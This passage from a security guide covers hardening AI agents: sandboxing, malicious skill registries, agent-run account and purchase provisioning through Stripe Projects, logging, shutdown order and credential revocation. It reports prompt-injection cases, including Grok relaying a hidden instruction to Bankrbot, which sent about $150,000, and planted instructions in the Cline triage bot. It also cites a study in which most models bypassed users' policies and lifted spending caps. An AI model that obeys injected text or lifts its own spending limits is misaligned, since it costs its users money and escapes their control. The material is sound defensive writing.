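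AWS advises that a tool's role should never have more privileges than the people who can use the tool. At the invented shop, anyone with an email address can get the support agent to run code, so the code should have no role. If the code needs a file from cloud storage, ordinary software outside the sandbox can fetch that one file and copy it in. An agent that does need a role should have separate roles for its code and its other components, because a component that retrieves passwords needs permissions that a calculator doesn't.

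Customers should also upgrade to version 1.18.1 or later. AWS says those who can't should not pass untrusted or model-generated package names to install_packages(). The shop could install in advance the one package its spreadsheet program needs.

### Packages, skills and tool servers from strangers

In the AgentCore case, an attacker had to hide a command in a package name. It is often easier to publish a harmful package, skill or tool server and wait for people to install it.

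OpenClaw users can get skills from a public registry, ClawHub. In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing it and found a coordinated campaign of malicious skills, since named ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The skills installed software that stole API keys for AI models, passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to servers.

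The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. A user who sorted by popularity could therefore have seen the malicious skill above the real one. Publishing a skill required only a short file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub didn't verify its publishers' identities, so nothing distinguished the attackers from honest newcomers.

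Most of these attacks resemble older attacks on software packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 247 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (35%) belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. Skills can disguise an attack in a new way because they run while the agent is working on a task. A skill can present reading a password as part of logging in, or collecting files as synchronisation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found the same pattern in 82 malicious skills that hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. In 35 of them, the main purpose was to steal credentials.

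A skill can also become malicious after a user has checked it. Skills.sh, another registry, downloads skills from their authors' GitHub repositories instead of storing them. *Context Matters* (2026) found 77 skills there that relied on five repositories an outsider could have taken over, and another 44 on SkillsDirectory that relied on two other such repositories. The researchers reserved the account names so that attackers couldn't use them.

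A listing in a reputable directory doesn't show that a tool server is secure. Anthropic, for example, reviews servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says it doesn't audit their security.

### Four checks before installing anything

| Check | What it helps against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | A component that changes after the review | One that was malicious from the start |
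| Accept only signed components from known publishers | Impostors and altered copies | A dishonest publisher, or an honest one whose signing key a thief has |
| Review the access it requests | A component that wants more than its job needs | Harmful use of access that it does need |
| Give each tool its own credential | One bad tool taking the keys of all the others | Misuse of that tool's own key |

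Pinning works best with a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file is altered. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes sandboxes whose software is pinned this way. But a pinned component doesn't update itself. A company that had pinned the AgentCore SDK at version 1.6.1 after the first fix would have stayed vulnerable to CVE-2026-16796 until somebody changed the pinned version. Each pinned component therefore needs a person who follows its security notices.

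A signature identifies a publisher but doesn't show what the software does. The 12 ClawHavoc accounts could have signed all their skills correctly. Signatures help only if the company also decides which publishers to trust, and it shouldn't base that decision on download counts.

A skill is harder to review than an ordinary program because it contains instructions as well as scripts, and the effect of those instructions varies. Pirch and colleagues explain that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation. The reviewer should therefore run the skill as well as read it, using a sandbox with fake credentials, and watch which files it opens and where it connects. A clean test is evidence that the skill is safe but not proof, because malicious code can wait before it acts.

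Separate credentials are the most useful of the four checks when the others fail. Suppose the invented shop unknowingly installs a malicious translation skill. If the skill runs in the same environment as the shop's other tools, it can take the keys for tickets, customer records and payments. If it runs in its own sandbox with only a key for a translation service, it can still steal that key and the text it translates, so the shop should remove names and addresses from the text first.

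### What isolation costs

The delay is usually small compared with the model's response time. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents*, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files took roughly 20% to 40% longer, but this hardly affected the agents' response times. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At 0.2 seconds each, starting a new microVM for each of the invented shop's 400 daily tickets would add a total of 80 seconds of waiting per day.

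Downloading software takes much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) measured 17.4 seconds to prepare a container with three common Python packages, including 15 seconds to download and unpack them. If the shop did this for each of its 400 daily tickets, customers would wait almost two hours in total. The shop can avoid most of that wait by storing a copy of the container with the packages already installed, which also lets it check them once instead of trusting a new download every time.

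Isolation can cause a much larger loss of function. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks each, first with no restrictions and then under progressively stricter limits. The strictest version combined a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade.

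Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but the cost of one run through all the tasks rose from about $46 to $123. GPT-5.6 Luna cost only 16% more, but its success rate fell by 18 percentage points. The drops in success are slightly overstated because the automatic grader rejected some valid solutions. The agents discovered the limits only through errors, so listing the rules in their instructions might have prevented some wasted attempts.

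Losing administrator rights accounted for 15.3 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. The network and file limits, plus some further privilege restrictions, accounted for only 2.7. Grok 4.5 lost 9 points without administrator rights and did slightly better under the strictest rules. A company that can't accept such losses could therefore let an agent keep administrator rights inside its own microVM and still restrict the network. An attacker would have more ways to try to break out of the microVM, but would find it harder to send data out.

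## Letting agents open accounts and buy services

In the examples so far, people at the invented shop opened the accounts and paid the bills. On April 30, 2026, the payments company Stripe and the hosting company Cloudflare launched a protocol that lets an agent do both. In Cloudflare's (2026) demonstration, a coding agent starts without a Cloudflare account and finishes with a live website on a domain name it bought along the way. The developer never copies an API key or gives the agent a card number.

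Developers use the protocol through Stripe Projects, a tool that was still in preview in late 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, no other major cloud provider offered anything comparable at launch, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required a person to create the account. An agent that sets up its own access can give itself too much access, so someone else has to set the limits.

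### From catalogue to credential

In this protocol, Stripe is the orchestrator, which already knows the user and vouches for them. Cloudflare is a provider, which sells the services. Any platform with signed-in users can also act as an orchestrator.

Suppose the invented shop's developer asks a coding agent to put a form for damaged deliveries online at a new web address. The work goes through these steps:

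1. The developer installs Stripe's command-line tool, a program that people and agents control with typed commands. The developer then logs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent requests the catalogue, a machine-readable list of the services on offer. It chooses a domain name and web hosting from Cloudflare.
3. The agent runs a command to add each service. Stripe tells Cloudflare who the user is, and Cloudflare accepts this in place of its own sign-up page.
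4. If the developer's Stripe email address already has a Cloudflare account, the developer has to approve the connection through OAuth. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account automatically.
5. For a paid service, Stripe adds a payment token to the request. Cloudflare can charge the developer with this token but doesn't get the card number.
6. Cloudflare returns an API token. Stripe's tool saves it, and the agent uses it to put the form online.

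The third step resembles the "Sign in with Google" button on many websites, except that Stripe also arranges the payment. It spares the user a series of sign-up forms, but it makes every provider depend on how well Stripe checks its users and how well those users protect their Stripe logins.

By late 2026, Stripe's catalogue listed 66 providers of hosting, databases, email, phone and other services. When a user wants an API key for an outside service, Stripe instructs the agent to check the catalogue before suggesting a manual sign-up. It also instructs the agent to suggest three to five more services after adding one. Stripe processes the payments, so it has an interest in these suggestions, and each one the user accepts adds another credential to protect.

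### Where a person has to act

Cloudflare says that a person must accept its terms of service but that no other human step is required. InfoQ counts four in practice: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. The last of these is outside the protocol, and a developer could leave it to the agent. Stripe's documentation supports a more detailed answer:

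| Step | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|
| Sign in to Stripe | Yes, and the agent should stop and wait |
| Add a payment method | Yes, once, before the first paid plan |
| Connect an existing provider account | Yes, once for each provider |
| Open a new provider account | Not at Cloudflare, but some providers ask |
| Accept a provider's terms | Yes, unless the command includes an option that accepts them |
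| Choose and buy a service | No, once the earlier steps are complete |
| Delete a service | The tool asks for confirmation, unless an option answers for the user |

Stripe recommends signing in, connecting accounts and adding a payment method before the agent starts, so that browser windows don't interrupt it. This lets a person decide in advance which accounts the agent may use, but the agent can then make its first purchase without anyone seeing a prompt. A provider can add its own check. Supabase's *Stripe Projects* describes a screen where the user confirms the first request before Supabase, a database company, creates anything.

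Stripe includes the option that accepts terms in a sample command that buys a paid analytics plan. *stripe projects*, a copy of a Stripe agent skill on another website, tells agents to rerun the command with this option if they encounter unaccepted terms. The introductory skill on Stripe's site doesn't include that advice, so it is unclear how many agents receive it.

Under the preview terms of March 18, Stripe (2026) treats the decision to provision a service as acceptance of the provider's terms. An agent could therefore commit its user to a contract that nobody has read. Few people read such terms anyway, so this may make little difference to a developer working alone, but it matters more at a company, where an employee might have asked a manager or lawyer whether the company could accept the contract.

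Automatic confirmation is more dangerous. Removing a service through Stripe Projects also deletes it at the provider, and the user can't undo this. If an agent mistook a live database for a test copy, the confirmation prompt might be the last chance to save the data.

### What happens to the credentials

Stripe Projects handles several parts of credential management well. It stores each credential in Stripe's online Secret Store and keeps an encrypted copy in a vault on the developer's computer. It hides the values when it lists credentials, and Stripe instructs agents never to display them. One command replaces a credential. If somebody commits a secret by mistake, Stripe advises replacing it before cleaning up the files.

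The payment token also keeps full card details from providers, but Stripe's terms allow it to give them the user's name, email address, billing address and the last four digits of a card.

The main weakness is that the tool writes credentials from the vault to a file named .env, which has the same risks as the plaintext files described earlier. The tool tells Git to ignore this file and prevents other user accounts on the computer from opening it, but neither restriction stops a coding agent or malware running under the developer's account from reading it. Stripe says the default file is for local development, but the tool can also write production credentials to a local file if the developer sets up a production environment.

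Access can also outlast the need for it. A connection to a provider lasts until someone removes it, and the developer can reuse it in later projects. If the invented shop tried an email provider once in May, its agent might still be able to use that connection in December. Even after the developer removes a service, its credentials stay in .env and the vault until the developer deletes them or refreshes the files.

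A key left over from a deleted service does no harm if it opened only that service, but it may do a lot if it covers the whole provider account. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that want to act as orchestrators, warns against assuming that a provider has cancelled old credentials after a removal. Disconnecting a provider leaves the services running and doesn't guarantee that the provider revokes its tokens. Some credentials have no expiry date. The shop should therefore refresh its files after removing a service and confirm with the provider that the old key no longer works.

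Stripe has since added separate environments for development and production. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents default to development, so an agent that goes "off-script" won't affect production. That claim is too strong, because the agent uses the same commands as the developer, including one that switches environments. The default should prevent many accidents, but it probably won't stop an agent that follows an attacker's instructions.

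### How a $100 limit adds up

At launch, according to Cloudflare, Stripe set a default limit of $100 a month on what an agent could spend with any one provider. Stripe's current documentation uses $100 only as an example, so users may want to check the limit on their own accounts.

Stripe enforces the limit separately for each provider, even when the user sets what the tool calls a global limit. With a $100 monthly limit, three providers can charge a total of $300 a month, or $3,600 a year if nobody notices. All 66 providers on the current list could charge $6,600 a month if each sold paid services.

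Stripe advises capping total spending by setting a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the budget. This works for providers the user already knows about, but an agent can add new ones, which get the global limit. Setting a very low global limit and raising it only for chosen providers is safer. Suppose the invented shop allows $40 a month for hosting, $20 for a database and $10 for email, and sets the global limit to $1. The three chosen providers can charge up to $70 a month and the other 63 up to $63, so the shop could lose at most $133 a month instead of $6,600, provided that the limits stay where the developer set them.

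An agent may be able to change its own spending limit. Stripe's *projects billing* gives a single command for changing a limit, in the same tool that the agent uses, and Stripe's documentation doesn't describe any separate approval. Stripe's skill for agents lists every Stripe command as allowed, not only those for finding and adding services. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models in a study by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps. The study didn't test Stripe Projects, but it is a good reason not to let an agent edit its own budget.

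How a spending limit works also depends on the provider. Prisma, which sells databases, rejects upgrades that would exceed the limit and counts extra usage charges towards it. Stripe warns other orchestrators that providers may respond differently when a limit is reached. One might keep a service running while another stops it, so a limit that protects the shop's money could take its delivery form offline.

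### Bad purchases without a break-in

An agent can waste money even if nobody has tampered with it. InfoQ cites a viewer who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. That mistake probably cost only a few dollars, but domain purchases are hard to reverse, and a company that printed the wrong address on its packaging would pay much more.

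InfoQ also reports a scenario from Patrick Hughes, a developer, in which an agent repeatedly retries a failing request, and each attempt adds a charge. By morning, a $5 task has cost $400. The default limit caps charges from a single provider at $100, so a loss that large would require a higher limit or several providers. Hughes recommends a budget for each run and a label on every purchase, so that a service can recognise a repeated request and charge for it only once.

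The preview version of Stripe's Provisioning API, which other orchestrators use, doesn't let them supply such labels. If a reply gets lost, the orchestrator can't safely resend the request, because the first one may have succeeded. Stripe tells orchestrators to record each intended purchase before requesting it. If the result is unclear, Stripe tells them to look up what happened and get the user's approval before trying again.

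How well an agent spends money also depends on its model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models did far worse against dishonest sellers, and even models from the same company can differ sharply. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks that involved dishonest sellers, but GPT-6 Luna passed only two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

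Repeated charges and charges above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 scams recorded in the benchmark. Ordinary software can catch both by checking receipts and price lists before each payment, without relying on the model's judgement.

Verifying a seller's identity wouldn't catch overcharging, because a genuine seller can deliver a genuine service and still charge too much (Srivastava and Paul, 2026, *Agentic Commerce Bench*). Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which offers software for detecting such charges. In their data, the median payment by an agent was $0.007, while one human review cost about $1, or 143 times as much, so having a person check every payment of that size makes no sense. Purchases through Stripe Projects are larger. Prisma's cheapest paid plan, for example, costs $10 a month, so spending $1 once to review a new subscription seems reasonable.

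### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Stripe makes users responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases they never authorised and those caused by bugs or by the model misinterpreting an instruction. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. Users must take disputes to the provider that sold the service. Stripe doesn't audit providers' security or guarantee their services. The terms also require users to act as businesses or professionals, so they can't rely on being treated as consumers.

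This is the misplaced incentive described in the section on economics. Stripe and the providers choose the defaults and earn money from purchases, while the user bears most of the loss from a bad purchase. Stripe still has some reason to be careful, since customers who receive surprise bills may leave.

Responsibility is less clear when several companies take part in one purchase. In *Are we ready to give AI agents the keys to the cloud?* (2026), Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech Research Group says that businesses need a defined process for resolving billing and provisioning problems with everyone involved. The invented shop could keep its own record of which agent ordered each service and who approved it, because the provider's invoice may show only the shop's name.

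### When an attacker controls the user's agent or login

An attacker who steers an honest user's agent can spend up to the user's limits, read the .env file or delete services. Similar attacks have already happened with other payment systems. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to pass a hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Bankrbot then sent tokens worth about $150,000. In another case, apparently by mistake, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about $450,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A limit of $100 per payment, enforced by the wallet, would have prevented nearly all of both losses.

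Stripe Projects may also expose coding agents to injected text. When a developer starts a project, the tool creates a file that tells coding agents how to use the chosen services, and this file includes documentation from the providers. A dishonest provider, or someone who altered an honest provider's documentation, might be able to plant instructions in that file. No public report describes such an attack, but Stripe tells other orchestrators to treat text from providers as untrusted and not to let it trigger purchases or bypass approval.

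That guide is stricter than Stripe's own tool in other ways. It says a coding agent should never call the Provisioning API directly. A user must give new approval for every purchase, removal and limit increase, after seeing the price and terms. If either changes before the purchase, the platform must ask again. In Stripe Projects, the agent runs the commands itself and can use options that skip prompts. The difference is partly justified, because an orchestrator's key can act for all its customers while a developer's login acts for only one, but requiring new approval each time would protect a single developer too.

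An attacker who takes over the developer's Stripe login can do more than one who steers a single agent. A signed-in user can set up an existing project on a new computer, and the tool then downloads the project's credentials, so the attacker wouldn't need the developer's laptop. The attacker could also buy from connected providers and open new accounts in the developer's name. OAuth offers some protection. If the developer has a Cloudflare account but has never connected it to Stripe, the attacker would normally need access to that account as well.

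The Stripe account thus becomes another place where many keys are stored together, like Salesloft and LiteLLM in the section on credentials, and it deserves the strongest login protection available. The developer should also be able to log in to each provider directly, to shut down services without going through Stripe. According to Render, a hosting provider, accounts opened through Stripe Projects belong to the developer. InfoQ relays a complaint that under an earlier scheme of this kind, accounts Fly.io created at Sentry, a monitoring service, were accessible only through Fly.io.

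### When the customer is a criminal

The controls described so far protect an honest user but do little if the user is a criminal. David Shipley of Beauceron Security raised this objection the day after the launch. In *Are we ready to give AI agents the keys to the cloud?*, he points out that security firms and police keep shutting down criminals' websites, so criminals constantly need new ones. Faster infrastructure setup is therefore "a huge win for them".

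Stripe and the providers can reply that their checks still apply. A customer needs a Stripe account and, for paid services, a working payment method. Stripe's terms bar anyone who is under government sanctions or whom Stripe has previously suspended, and Stripe may verify a user's identity. Each provider can enforce its own acceptable-use rules. Having one orchestrator behind many accounts might also help investigators, because Stripe could link a phishing site at one provider to an email account at another.

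These checks are useful but have gaps. Criminals can use stolen cards and identities, and the terms allow Stripe to check identities but don't require it to. Spending limits won't deter a criminal who controls the Stripe account, since account holders can raise their own limits. A phishing site costs little anyway, and some providers offer free plans. If Stripe bans a user, the user's sites may stay online until each provider removes them, because the provider accounts don't belong to Stripe.

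Providers may also have trouble seeing who is behind an agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that the servers agents visit often see only an intermediary rather than the user. Cloudflare also offers Temporary Accounts, another route that needs less setup. It says they let any agent put a program online in seconds, without meeting "a wall built for humans". Stripe's identity checks can't help with these accounts unless Cloudflare links the accounts to a known user.

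As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published reports of criminals abusing Stripe Projects. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because a phishing page looks the same however its owner opened the account, and a provider that removes one has little reason to announce how the customer signed up. The malicious Spaces on Hugging Face show that criminals could already get cheap hosting quickly and on a large scale without Stripe Projects. Shipley is probably right that faster provisioning helps criminals, but nobody has measured how much.

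### Other ways to give an agent money

Stripe also offers agents a digital wallet, Link. Its *link-cli* gives an agent a one-time payment credential instead of a monthly allowance with each provider. FluxaPay, a smaller company, lets agents pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. This comparison relies on the companies' own descriptions.

| | Stripe Projects | Link | FluxaPay |
|---|---|---|---|
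| What it does | Opens accounts, pays and delivers credentials | Pays | Pays |
| How it limits spending | A monthly limit for each provider | A separate credential for each purchase | One monthly limit for each agent across all sellers |
| Where it works | Providers in Stripe's catalogue | Online shops that take cards, for US Link accounts only | Sellers that accept its form of payment |

FluxaPay's limit is closer to what most people mean by a budget. If the invented shop set it to $100, the agent could spend $100 a month in total, however many sellers it used. Above that, the user must approve the next payment or raise the limit. But setting the limit to zero turns it off, so a user who meant to stop all spending could remove the cap by mistake. Each agent also has its own limit, so running several agents raises the total they can spend.

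Link suits occasional purchases, since a one-time credential is of little use to a thief after the agent has used it. It is less convenient for hosting or a database, where the bill changes every month. The user also still has to open the account and manage its credentials. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* covers product searches, checkout and delivery for ordinary shopping.

None of these schemes is safest for every purpose. For the invented shop's delivery form, the best arrangement would combine Stripe's way of delivering credentials with FluxaPay's single limit, but no company in this comparison offers both.

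### Controls for each party

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, including spending caps, time limits, approved sellers, emergency revocation and a threshold above which a person must approve a payment. In Stripe Projects, Stripe is the orchestrator and is closest to the wallet, so it is best placed to add most of these.

Stripe's most valuable addition would be a shared limit across all providers that only a person could raise, using a screen the agent can't operate. A person could also use that screen to approve new providers, unfamiliar terms and deletions. Connections to providers could expire after a few months without use, and removing a service could also remove its credentials from the developer's computer. Banna says Stripe plans "deeper security primitives" for agents that act on their own, but gives no details. Stripe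 could also alert the other providers when one reports a customer for fraud.

Providers should issue credentials with narrow scopes and short lifetimes, and cancel them when the user removes the service. They can copy Supabase's confirmation screen and Prisma's price check. They should also guard against abuse from accounts that come through Stripe as carefully as from any others, for example by limiting how much email an account can send in its first week. Sellers can buy some of this protection. According to *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026), merchants that use the payments company Spreedly can now screen orders from agents before taking payment. Spreedly and Riskified both sell the service and gain from concern about fraud.

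The user can act without waiting for either. The invented shop's developer could take these precautions before starting the agent:

- Use a separate Stripe account for the project, especially if the shop also takes customers' payments through Stripe, and protect its login well.
- Pay with a card whose limit the bank enforces, so that the agent can't raise it.
- Set a low global limit and a higher one for each chosen provider.
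- Let the agent search the catalogue freely, but require approval for commands that buy or delete services, change limits or switch environments.
- Leave out the options that accept terms and confirmations automatically, except in a test project with no valuable data.
- Check the list of services before using a shared project link, because such a link can set up everything on the list at once.

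## Detecting misuse, stopping an agent and retiring it

Narrow tokens and spending caps limit the harm a misled agent can do, but somebody still has to notice the problem and stop it. In the invented shop, that person first needs a usable record of what the support agent did.

### What a log entry should contain

An investigator should be able to start from one refund and work back to the ticket that led to it. The payment service's log isn't enough, because the service never received the ticket. The shop's credential broker, or the refund tool's code, has to write a fuller entry. For the cracked kettle, it might look like this (all values are invented):

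| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 09:14:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| User | customer-48213, logged in | Identifies the person the agent was working for |
| Agent | support-agent, version 12 | Identifies the agent and its instructions at the time |
| Task | Ticket 7719, "damaged" | Gives the reason for the action |
| Tool | refund | Shows what kind of action it was |
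| Arguments | Order 55102, $32, original card | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Credential | payment-key-07 | Tells the shop which key to revoke |
| Decision | Allowed: under $50, first refund for this order | Shows which rule let the request through |
| Result | Payment reference R-90417 | Links the entry to the payment service's log |

The log entry identifies the payment key by a label, because storing the key itself would create another place to steal it from. An investigator would need the full conversation to find injected text, but it belongs in a separate store that fewer people can open. The shop should also log the calls it refuses. If the agent suddenly requests 20 other customers' orders, it has probably read something hostile, even if every request failed.

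The agent should not be able to change or delete its log. In August 2025, thieves who stole data through Salesloft's Drift chatbot deleted the jobs they had used to copy it. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logs survived. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, used remaining logs to reconstruct the theft to the second.

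An outside service's logs may not show which credential was used for a request. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that Google's console groups requests made with any deleted API key under the label "UNKNOWN". An investigator therefore can't tell whether these requests come from a thief or from a forgotten program still using an old key.

### Why misuse looks normal

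Security teams often look for failed logins and malicious software. A misled agent may produce neither, because it uses valid credentials and a trusted identity to make permitted calls. The amount of text in agents' logs is also a problem. Haunted Lighthouse (2026), summarising the Australian-led guidance, describes the logs as repetitive and loosely structured, with long chains of reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* points out that agents can also act faster than people can review their actions.

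Straiker's *36% of Successful AI Coding Agent Attacks End in Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that 91% of the company's successful test attacks on productivity agents "left no trace". This is weak evidence of how often real attacks go unnoticed, because Straiker sells security for agents and the figure depends on what counts as a trace and which logs the testers checked.

In the theft at Cloudflare, the thief logged in to the company's Salesforce account with the Drift chatbot's own credential and spent several days learning how the account worked, including how many requests Salesforce would accept. Cloudflare thinks the thief looked up this limit to avoid detection. There were still signs of misuse, such as logins from unfamiliar internet addresses and a bulk export of support cases, and Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for both.

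The most useful checks compare an agent's action with the task behind it. In the invented shop, a lookup for a customer with no open ticket should raise an alert, even if the credential is valid. Unusual volume is also a good indicator of misuse. The shop normally receives about 80 refund requests a day, so an agent issuing 20 refunds a minute would reach that total in four minutes.

A patient attacker is much harder to catch, because two false refunds a day would barely change the total. At $50 each, they would still cost the shop about $3,000 a month. The support manager could find some by checking a weekly random sample of refunds against photographs or returned goods.

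An alert at 3 a.m. is of little use if nobody reads it until 9, so the payment service should pause refunds automatically when they exceed a set rate. A false alarm makes some customers wait until morning for their refunds, which is a minor problem for a shop.

### Stopping an agent in the right order

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends an emergency shutdown for agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, but switching off the model isn't enough. Its credentials may still work, and so may anything it has created. The invented shop could use this order:

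1. Halt new actions. Turn off refunds at the payment service, pause the ticket queue and cancel scheduled runs. This takes seconds and is easy to undo, so staff can do it before they are sure that anything is wrong.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens and keys at every service. Include refresh tokens, which could otherwise obtain new access tokens.
3. End open sessions. At some services, a program that has already logged in stays logged in after its password or token stops working.
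4. Cut the agent's network access. Code that still has a working token then can't use it from the shop's server. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the shop has to disable it there.
5. Remove what the agent created, such as API keys, accounts, email-forwarding rules, scheduled jobs and other agents. Save copies and the logs first, because investigators will need them.

Removal comes last because a running agent could recreate what was removed. Pausing the agent won't stop someone who has copied a key, so the first step has to include the payment service and the second should follow immediately. Telling the agent to stop does not replace any of these steps, since the model may not follow the instruction.

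The shop should also replace any credentials in data that the agent or thief could read. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into messages. It found no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

The first response to a breach can miss some of the stolen credentials. Eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read a few Google Workspace accounts. When some of the credentials stored on a platform are stolen, its customers should assume that all of them were.

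### Why a revoked credential may still work

A service can check a token with its issuer on every request, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds a delay and stops the service from working when the issuer is offline. Alternatively, the issuer can sign the token so that the service can check the signature and expiry date itself. This is faster, but the service accepts a revoked token until it expires.

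ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes this problem in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for companies. In most cases, Entra ID applies a company's access rules only when it issues a token. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, which could take up to an hour to detect that an administrator had deleted a user's account.

Short token lifetimes reduce the delay. A five-minute token stops working within five minutes of revocation, provided nobody can renew it. But the agent must get a new token 12 times an hour, so a brief failure of the login service can stop it from working. According to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, Microsoft first tried shorter lifetimes and found that they hurt performance and reliability without removing the risk.

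Microsoft's other answer is continuous access evaluation. A service subscribes to important events at Entra ID, such as an administrator disabling an account, and rejects the affected tokens within minutes. Microsoft began with its email, chat and file-sharing services. Because of these checks, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, which is reasonable as long as every service that accepts a long-lived token receives the events and acts on them.

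Continuous access evaluation gives agents less protection than employees. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers software identities only for requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the API for data in Microsoft 365. It excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for programs running in its cloud. An agent that uses Entra ID to reach another service may therefore keep its access until its token expires.

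API keys can also keep working after they are deleted, even though people expect deletion to be immediate. In each of ten trials, Leon, who works for the security vendor Aikido, created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

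| Credential | How long it can work after someone cancels it |
|---|---|
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Standard Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16 |
| Ordinary Entra ID access token | Until it expires, normally after 60 to 90 minutes |
| Entra ID token with continuous checks | Minutes, at services that support them |

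The first four rows come from Leon, who takes the AWS figure from earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae. The last two draw on Graslie and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Google at first declined to fix its delay but reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug on May 22, 2026, so the delay may be shorter now. Leon advised treating key deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for requests during that time.

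A deleted AWS key can keep working for four seconds, and Agavriloae showed that this is long enough to create new credentials. The shop should therefore check for new keys after revoking the old ones as well as before.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an attacker gets the example shop's agent to issue 20 refunds a minute, each for $50, and the payment service enforces only the $50 limit on each refund. The shop loses $1,000 a minute, or $30,000 if stopping the refunds takes 30 minutes.

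Now suppose the payment service also refuses any refund that would take the total for the past 60 minutes above $500. The attacker reaches the limit after ten refunds, which takes 30 seconds. No more refunds go through until the first ones are an hour old, so a 30-minute delay costs $500.

| Time until the refunds stop | Loss without the hourly limit | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | $16,000 | $500 |
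| 30 minutes | $30,000 | $500 |
| 90 minutes | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 8 hours | $480,000 | $4,000 |

The limit has to cover any 60-minute period. If it reset at the start of each hour, an attacker could take $500 at 1:59 and another $500 at 2:00. An hourly limit alone would also allow about $12,000 a day, so the shop should keep its daily limit of 100 refunds, which limits the loss to $5,000 a day.

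Honest customers should rarely notice the hourly limit. Even if all 80 daily requests were for $50, they would total $4,000, or about $167 an hour if spread evenly. But after a bad delivery, the shop might reach the limit by mid-morning, and the support manager would have to approve the rest.

This works for money because the payment service can count it. Data theft is harder to stop because a single export may be all the thief needs. The thief copied Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even disabling the credential five minutes after an alert would have been too late. A limit on how many records the credential could export would have helped more.

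### How long two real responses took

Cloudflare was one of over 700 organisations that the Drift thefts may have affected, a figure CyberScoop attributes to Google's Austin Larsen. In the other case, Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, set up an AI model in December 2025 to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report, and the model could run commands. Its permissions were limited, but it shared stored files with the process that released new versions of Cline. An attacker who injected text into a report could have used those files to reach the release credentials.

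The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company didn't act until Khan published it on February 9. Cline then removed the AI model's access within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Cline checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

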